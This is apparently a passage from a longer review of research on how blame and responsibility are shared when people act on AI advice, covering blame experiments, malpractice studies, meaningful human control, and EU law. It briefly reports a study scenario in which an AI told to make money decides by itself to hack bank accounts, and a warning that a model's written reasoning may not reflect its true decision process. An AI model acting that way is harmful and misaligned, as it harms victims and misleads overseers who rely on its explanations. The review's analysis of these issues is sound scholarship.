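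Suppose, using invented figures, that people would give a clinician 90 points of blame out of 100 for a bad decision she made alone, 75 if a program had advised her and 65 if a colleague had. The program's advice would then reduce her blame compared with deciding alone, but increase it compared with asking a colleague. Leib and colleagues compared punishment for decisions made alone, with a program's advice and with a person's advice. Selfish advice reduced punishment equally whether it came from a program or a person.

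Blame also depends on what the AI does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read about a person and an AI system who together cause losses by hacking bank accounts. The researchers varied who gave the instructions and who chose the crime, and participants rated how much the person and the AI were each to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

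| What happens in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The human tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI tells the human to hack accounts, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and the human decides to hack accounts | 94 | 26 |

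When only the human or only the AI chose the crime, people put more blame on the one that chose it. When one ordered the crime and the other carried it out, people blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI system as less able to refuse an order. Nyilasy and colleagues give a similar explanation, but Carro and Lagnado did vary who made the choice.

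The story in which the AI tells a person to hack accounts is the closest to the use of a prescriptive tool, since the AI recommends a harmful act and the person performs it. The person received much more of the blame, but the AI also received a substantial share. However, few decision-support tools recommend crimes, and a clinician who follows a flawed ranking intends no harm, so people would probably judge the clinician less severely than the hacker.

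Participants also blamed the user less when the story mentioned someone or something else. In one version, participants learned that the developer had released the AI without safety tests. This significantly lowered blame for the user who had only asked for money, but hardly changed blame for the AI. In another version, Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. These comparisons are between groups recruited for different studies, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

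Participants in the bank studies and the experiment on selfish advice were not asked about a developer, so they could divide responsibility only between a person and a machine, or between two people. In a real complaint, A's family would probably hear about the company that chose the five-year horizon and the hospital that bought the program. The family might then blame the clinician less than these experiments suggest.

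The format of the question matters too. On a single slider, giving the AI more responsibility means giving the human less. Separate scales let people blame both heavily, and in the hacking stories the two ratings often added up to more than 100.

### The doctor who overrules the AI

A central question in a malpractice case is whether the doctor acted reasonably. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave participants a story about a doctor treating Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. The doctor consults the hospital's AI system about Ella's chemotherapy. The system recommends either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor either accepts or rejects the recommendation. Each participant read one of the four resulting versions, assigned at random. The treatment harms Ella in all four.

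Participants imagined judging Ella's lawsuit and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 American laypeople, 248 German physicians and 1,358 German laypeople. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while American courts commonly leave such questions to a jury. The table shows the average ratings by the dose Ella received.

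| Dose given | What the doctor did | American laypeople | German physicians | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted the AI's advice | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected non-standard advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Accepted the AI's advice | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Rejected standard advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated accepting the advice as significantly more reasonable than rejecting it. The difference was about 0.7 points for American laypeople and German physicians, and 0.5 for German laypeople. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, no group rated either response as significantly more reasonable.

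The AI's support also protected a doctor who departed from standard care. American laypeople gave a non-standard dose a score of 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had advised against it. The difference was larger among German physicians (6.07 versus 5.31), but German laypeople gave the two cases nearly the same score.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people's judgments reflect both standard care and the AI's advice, and that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The American results fit these conclusions well. The German results support them less, because the physicians surveyed gave the same high rating to doctors who accepted either kind of advice. These physicians may have cared mainly about whether the doctor followed the AI, but a sample of 248 is too small to be sure. They also worked at four university hospitals and may not resemble court-appointed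 experts.

All the averages were above the middle of the scale, so people didn't see any of the decisions as clearly unreasonable. The experiment compared following an AI system's advice with rejecting it. It had no version without an AI system, so it doesn't show whether a doctor who consults one is safer from a lawsuit than a doctor who never does.

The results still give doctors a reason to defer. A doctor who thinks the standard dose is wrong for her patient takes a larger legal risk if the AI recommends that dose and she overrules it. The senior clinician might face a similar risk if the program's ranking matched usual practice. If she overruled it and the patient she passed over died, the family's lawyer could point out that she had ignored both the program and usual practice.

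### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of the person closest to the failure.

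*Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 patients and 11 physicians in Belgium about an AI tool that would help doctors decide who needs a biopsy. The physicians accepted that they would be responsible for the diagnosis, but pointed out that they do not control how such systems are designed or how they work. One radiologist thought developers should take responsibility, and said the software was not worth its price if doctors had to supervise everything and still be responsible.

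The patients wanted a doctor to be responsible. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." They were also more willing to accept a mistake by a doctor than one by an AI system. Koshmanova and colleagues connect this with the doctor's ability to explain herself. Patients may therefore want a doctor who can explain a decision rather than one they can punish.

The same researchers surveyed 51 patients, of whom 23 said they would want such a tool for their own diagnosis and 23 were unsure. About half of those who were unsure or unwilling were highly concerned about who would be accountable for errors. The sample was small and came from a single hospital, and most of the patients said AI had played no part in their own diagnosis.

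The experiments on blame only partly support Elish's idea. People put more responsibility on a bank employee when her partner is an AI system. But a crumple zone involves unfair blame, and whether blame is unfair depends on how much control the person had. Participants in the bank studies did not know who had caused the mistake, so their answers may have been a reasonable guess. In the hacking stories, when the AI chose the crime by itself, people blamed it more than the user, which is the opposite of a crumple zone. The risk of unfair blame seems greatest when a person takes the last step, as users of decision-support tools normally do.

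### Do people feel less responsible themselves?

A person's sense of responsibility may affect how carefully she decides. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, studied this sense of responsibility with a version of the dictator game, in which one side divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In their version, either two people or a person and a computer decided together how to divide the money.

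People who shared the decision with a computer felt about as responsible and guilty as people who shared it with another person, and they made similar choices. But people made more selfish choices when they shared the decision with a computer than when they decided alone. Having a partner at all may therefore matter more than whether the partner is a human or a machine.

The finding about felt responsibility is somewhat uncertain. In a conference version with the same title, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported that the type of partner strongly affected how responsible people felt, but the published version reports no effect. In both versions, the type of partner had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on people's choices.

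Leib and colleagues mention an earlier study of their own, consistent with the published version, in which people felt they shared responsibility with an adviser to the same extent whether it was a person or an AI system. They also cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. That preference could be sensible even if both kinds of advice feel equally reassuring, because a manager may expect her boss to accept "I asked a colleague" more readily than "I asked the computer". The bank studies suggest she would be right.

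Responsibility is part of a doctor's job, which makes medicine different from a game about money. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors in Germany training as general practitioners. All used AI, 15 of them at least several times a week, often to look for diagnoses they might have missed. Eleven said that a doctor cannot pass responsibility to the AI. They did not think a doctor could justify a decision by saying that a language model had recommended it.

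They nevertheless said they felt relieved. An "outside perspective" made decisions feel easier, even though the doctor's responsibility had not changed. Several thought this feeling could be misleading. Seven worried that AI support might lead doctors to feel less responsible or leave decisions to the machine. One said that responsibility would be truly shared only if a manufacturer accepted legal liability for its system's answers.

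These interviews show that some doctors notice a difference between the responsibility they feel and the responsibility they have, but they don't show how common this is or whether it changes what doctors do. The trainees may have found it easier to say that doctors in general could feel less responsible than to admit feeling that way themselves. The researchers also didn't measure how the trainees felt about similar decisions made without AI.

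A trainee who has checked her diagnosis against another source may have good reason to feel relieved, if the source is reliable and does not just repeat what she suggested to it. Nine of the trainees described the danger of a false sense of security when the AI agreed with them or sounded certain.

One trainee explained that a hospital doctor who is unsure can call a senior physician, whereas a doctor alone in a general practice is more inclined to ask AI. Either the physician or the AI may confirm the diagnosis and reassure the trainee. But a trainee who gets bad advice from a chatbot will have to answer for it alone, because a chatbot, unlike a senior physician, cannot be held to account.

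## How can a human still answer for the decision?

A hospital can require a named clinician to sign every decision about a bed. A's family then knows whom to ask, but the clinician may understand the ranking no better than they do. Philosophers and lawmakers have tried to say what else she needs in order to answer for the decision, and one recent experiment tested whether reminding doctors of their responsibility makes them decide better.

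### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but nobody had explained in detail what that meant. For example, a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the attack but has very little control over it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the idea into two conditions that engineers could design for. They adapted these conditions from Fischer and Ravizza's account of control, and counted machines as well as people as part of the process that leads to an action.

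The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them, reliably enough that it would have behaved differently if either had been different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A bed program could have a good record for a similarly bad reason, such as relying on which ward a patient came from.

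The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though no one meant any harm. The bed program fails in the same way if its developers know about the five-year horizon but think the program's use is the hospital's business, and the clinicians accept responsibility without knowing about the horizon.

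The person who meets the condition doesn't have to be present when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly think that users have a duty to check in advance whether a tool will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. The clinicians would therefore have to ask about time horizons before the first night, and the developer would be at fault if the answer was hard to find.

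A decision can meet both conditions and still be bad. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway is in control of it and fully to blame.

Researchers also disagree about what the standard requires. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a literature review, found tracing in 17 of the publications it covered and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

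### Whose reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons the system should track. In their view, the system may sometimes ignore the operator's reasons if it responds well enough to those of other relevant people, such as designers or legislators. They accept that choosing those people is a moral decision on which others may disagree.

Suppose, in the bed case, the developer wanted to count five years, the hospital's policy is to save as many lives as possible, and one clinician cares most about years of life gained. The program tracks only the developer's reasons. Whether it meets the condition depends on whose reasons ought to count, and the clinicians were already arguing about that before they had a program.

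Kozlovski calls this a primary challenge for the framework, but mainly objects that even when everyone agrees whose reasons count, those reasons may not favour one option. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and for many people it would not. Similarly, A's extra years and B's better chance of survival might leave the clinicians free to choose either patient.

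A program can always produce a ranking by giving every reason a number, but the ranking may impose an order that the reasons do not have. Kozlovski imagines an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages or poor conditions. The officer could negotiate with them or punish them, and no calculation would show that either response was better.

A program could flag such cases and leave them to a person, though it would be much less useful if such cases were common. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that a person facing such a choice can commit herself to one option and so give herself a reason to take it. On that view, the senior clinician could tell A's family that there were good reasons for either choice and that she chose C. The family might prefer the coin toss that Sade allowed. Either approach would be more honest than presenting the program's order as the right answer.

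### Giving people the tool's reasons

Herbert, the executive who turned down April, also appears in an argument that Baum and colleagues made in 2022 and that Kozlovski examines. This time he rejects her because a hiring tool recommended it. The tool is biased against Black women, but it is an accredited product, and he has good grounds to believe that it is fair. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the description that matters morally.
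2. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her.
3. He is therefore not directly to blame for the discrimination.
4. If the tool gave its reasons, he could recognise a bad one, and he would then be responsible for accepting or rejecting the advice.

A tool's reasons matter most when its recommendation differs from the person's judgment. Suppose Herbert put April among his top three candidates and the tool left her out. It may have detected a pattern he missed, such as that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs, or it may be biased. Without its reasons, he can't tell which, so he can only guess whether to follow it. He could follow the tool only when its recommendation matches his own, but then it would never change his decision.

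This seems too strict for tools with a known record. A program that chooses between two diagnoses might be wrong in 2 cases out of 100, while the doctor using it is wrong in 10 others. They disagree in those 12 cases, and the program is right in 10 of them, so always following it would reduce her mistakes from 10 to 2. She can reasonably say that she followed the program because it is right more often than she is. That justifies relying on it in general, but not the diagnosis of a particular patient.

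A value judgment has no such record. Nobody can check whether counting only five years was right in 98 cases out of 100, so a clinician cannot defend the ranking by its past success and needs to know the reasons for it. Zeiser's remedies, such as showing users the tool's values, serve a similar purpose.

Baum and colleagues want explanations to state briefly the reasons for and against a recommendation and how strong each one is. Kozlovski shows how a true explanation can still be inadequate. A meal planner recommends a banana instead of a pear "because of its creaminess". The banana is creamy, but the pear is sweet, and the planner has not explained why creaminess matters more than sweetness. A doctor has the same problem if she knows only that one patient got an organ instead of another because of his age. To defend the choice to the other patient, she needs to know how the system weighed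 age against everything else, including the trade-offs its developers built in.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

An explanation can also be false. Kozlovski points out that if a tool weighs thousands of variables, each may contribute very little, and any short list of reasons will mislead. A common solution is to build a second, simpler model to interpret the first, but its account may be plausible without describing how the first model reached its result. Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but Barez and colleagues, whom Kozlovski quotes, warn that this text can look convincing "while not faithfully reflecting the true decision process of the model".

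A false explanation may be worse than none. Suppose the hiring tool ranked April low because of her postcode, but the explanation it displays is that she changes jobs often. Herbert confirms this on her CV and rejects her with a clear conscience. When the panel questions him, he sincerely gives the wrong reason.

He could test the explanation instead of trusting it. If other candidates who change jobs just as often rank near the top, something else is affecting April's rank. He could also run her application again with a different postcode to see whether her rank changes. He can run these tests without an account of the tool's reasoning, because they measure what it does. But they take time, and testing one application reveals little about a pattern. The company is better placed to run them on thousands of applications before it buys the tool.

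Kozlovski also quotes a later book in which Santoni de Sio argues that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. Training, complaint procedures and clear roles can matter as much.

### Reminding doctors that they are responsible

Even a clinician who has good explanations may not read them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a reliable tool makes it worse. Someone who has seen dozens of correct rankings in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one and little practice at finding mistakes.

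An obvious remedy is to tell the user clearly that she is responsible. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this in an online experiment with 105 licensed physicians. They randomly assigned the physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group.

Each physician was given ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each one, she made a diagnosis and rated her confidence in it. She then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and rationale. If the two diagnoses differed, she could revise hers and rate her confidence again.

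The control group got no instructions about responsibility. The other three groups read a statement before the cases on how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers, and they saw a matching prompt during the cases. One group bore full responsibility, one shared it equally with the developers, and one had what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, with reminders when the physician and the AI disagreed.

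| Group | Share of diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference. Physicians who got reminders when there was a disagreement were right in about 7.2 cases out of ten, compared with 5.9 in the control group (P = .004). The true gain could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1 cases. Physicians who shared responsibility equally got about one case fewer right than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance (P = .07).

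The last column measures calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy, and lower is better. Liu and Wu converted confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the difference between confidence and accuracy. The results make most sense if they compared each physician's average confidence with her share of correct answers. A physician who was 70% confident in all ten diagnoses and got seven right would then score a perfect 0, even if she had no idea which three were wrong. If they had scored each case separately, counting a correct diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the same physician would score 0.42. With that method, a group average of 0.04 would require near-certainty about every correct diagnosis and almost no confidence in any wrong one.

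On this reading, the reminders made physicians' overall confidence more realistic, but may not have helped them recognise their mistakes. The equal-responsibility group did significantly worse than the control group (P < .001). Since they were right only half the time, most of them must have been overconfident. If they all were, their average confidence was about 88%.

Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility may have led these physicians to leave some of the thinking to the AI. They did not measure how responsible anyone felt, so this is a guess. It is also hard to explain why the equal-responsibility and reminder groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the other two groups. All four groups started with similar accuracy. If GPT-5.2 was nearly always right, as one might expect on examination questions, following it more often should have helped both groups.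 If it was often wrong, the reminders may have helped physicians tell good advice from bad. Nobody can choose between these explanations without knowing how often GPT-5.2 was right.

It is also unclear whether the reminder or the responsibility rule caused the improvement, because the reminder group and the full-responsibility group read different rules and saw different prompts. Prompts alone are not enough, since the full-responsibility group also saw prompts and did no better than the control group. But a neutral message at the moment of disagreement, such as "Your diagnosis differs from the AI's, so please check both", might have worked just as well as the reminder. A better experiment would give every physician the same rule and vary only the reminder, with a neutral version for comparison.

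Liu and Wu acknowledge that nobody in the experiment could lose a licence or face a lawsuit, and that physicians may start to ignore reminders that appear every day. A more basic limit is that the cases had correct answers. A reminder can prompt a physician to look again at a blood test. It might also prompt the three clinicians to ask whether a five-year horizon is fair, but only if they knew about the horizon, and no one could score their answer as right or wrong. If they agreed with the ranking from the start, a reminder triggered by disagreement would never appear.

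### Should a person decide even if the machine is right?

All these arrangements are meant to help a person catch a machine's mistakes. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that some decisions need a person even if the machine makes no mistakes. Her argument concerns doctors, judges and others with duties to particular people. She thinks that someone who is sentenced to life in prison, or whose insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for their life.

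Susienka's argument relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect we owe people simply as persons. To show this respect, a judge must see the defendant as a moral equal, face the consequences of the sentence and accept it as her own decision. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. An AI system cannot bear this weight because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability, and a judge who only reads out the system's result does not bear it either.

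She argues that handing such decisions to machines also harms the people who would have made them. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a real defendant may begin to ask whether the law is right. If machines apply the law, fewer people will face that question, and citizens may lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

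Susienka doubts that people assigned to review the machine's decisions would often overrule it, because they would be under pressure to agree and to work quickly. They could end up as "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for decisions they had little control over.

A more serious difficulty is that the right could lead to more wrongful imprisonment. Suppose judges wrongly jail 10 defendants in 100 and a program would wrongly jail 6. Insisting on judges would send four more people in every 100 to prison by mistake, and it is hard to see how this respects their dignity. Susienka accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, but argues that something of value is still lost. She would also let people choose an AI judge, for instance if they belong to a group that courts have treated unfairly.

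That works for a defendant, who can give up her own right, but less well for the bed, because A might want the program to decide while B and C want a person. Susienka's argument still allows a compromise in which the clinicians use the program's predictions, study each patient's situation, make a decision they accept as their own, and explain it to the families themselves. They would need time and the program's reasons, and a hospital that bought the program to save time might not give them enough of either.

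She also gives a weaker supporting argument, that a person deserves a judgment about their own case rather than a report about people like them. Doctors also judge patients by what happened to similar patients. But a doctor can do better than a tool at listening to something no one thought to record, such as that a patient's sister is flying in tomorrow to say goodbye.

### What European law requires

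Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, express their own view and contest the decision.

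An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay, and a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A tool that officially only gives advice can therefore fall under Article 22. Similar reasoning could apply to a hiring tool whose ranking determines which applications anybody reads.

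The EU's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. *Article 14*, available online from the European Commission, requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the systems' capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. The rule resembles the tracing condition, although it does not require anyone to endorse the tool's values.

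Knowing about automation bias helps only a little. The doctor whose program is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 may understand the bias fully and still be unable to tell which 2 they are. She may also have a legal reason to defer, since people in mock malpractice judgments thought that when a program's advice matched standard care, rejecting it was less reasonable than accepting it. One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

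These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July to delay them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to another law firm, Cobalt, the earlier date covers recruitment tools and the later one medical devices.

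Different rules decide who pays for harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that first reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. She must show that the product was defective and that it caused the harm, but a court can presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not discrimination, so it would not help April. A's family might struggle too, because a developer could argue that a five-year horizon is a deliberate choice and not a defect.

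Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, propose a broader change for complex technologies. Developers, buyers and users shape such tools together, and each has some control but nobody has all of it. They therefore argue that the law should presume each of them liable unless they prove they had no control, and that each should pay in proportion to their control. Their duties would also differ, so an engineer who notices a risk might have to report it but not fix it.

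A's family would benefit mainly because they would no longer have to find out who was at fault. The developer, the hospital and the clinician would each have to explain what they controlled, much as in Floridi's procedure, where everyone starts out responsible. Custers and colleagues cite the proposed AI Liability Directive as a step in this direction. It would also have eased the burden of proof, but the European Commission has since withdrawn it.

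With proportional shares, A's family would lose the developer's share if the developer went bankrupt. The Product Liability Directive reduces this risk by letting an injured person claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies.

Custers and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could discourage innovation and lead to disputes about who controlled what. It could also reward ignorance, since people who know little about a tool can more easily deny having had any control over it. A hospital might then prefer not to learn how its program ranks patients. Custers and colleagues suggest mandatory training to prevent this.
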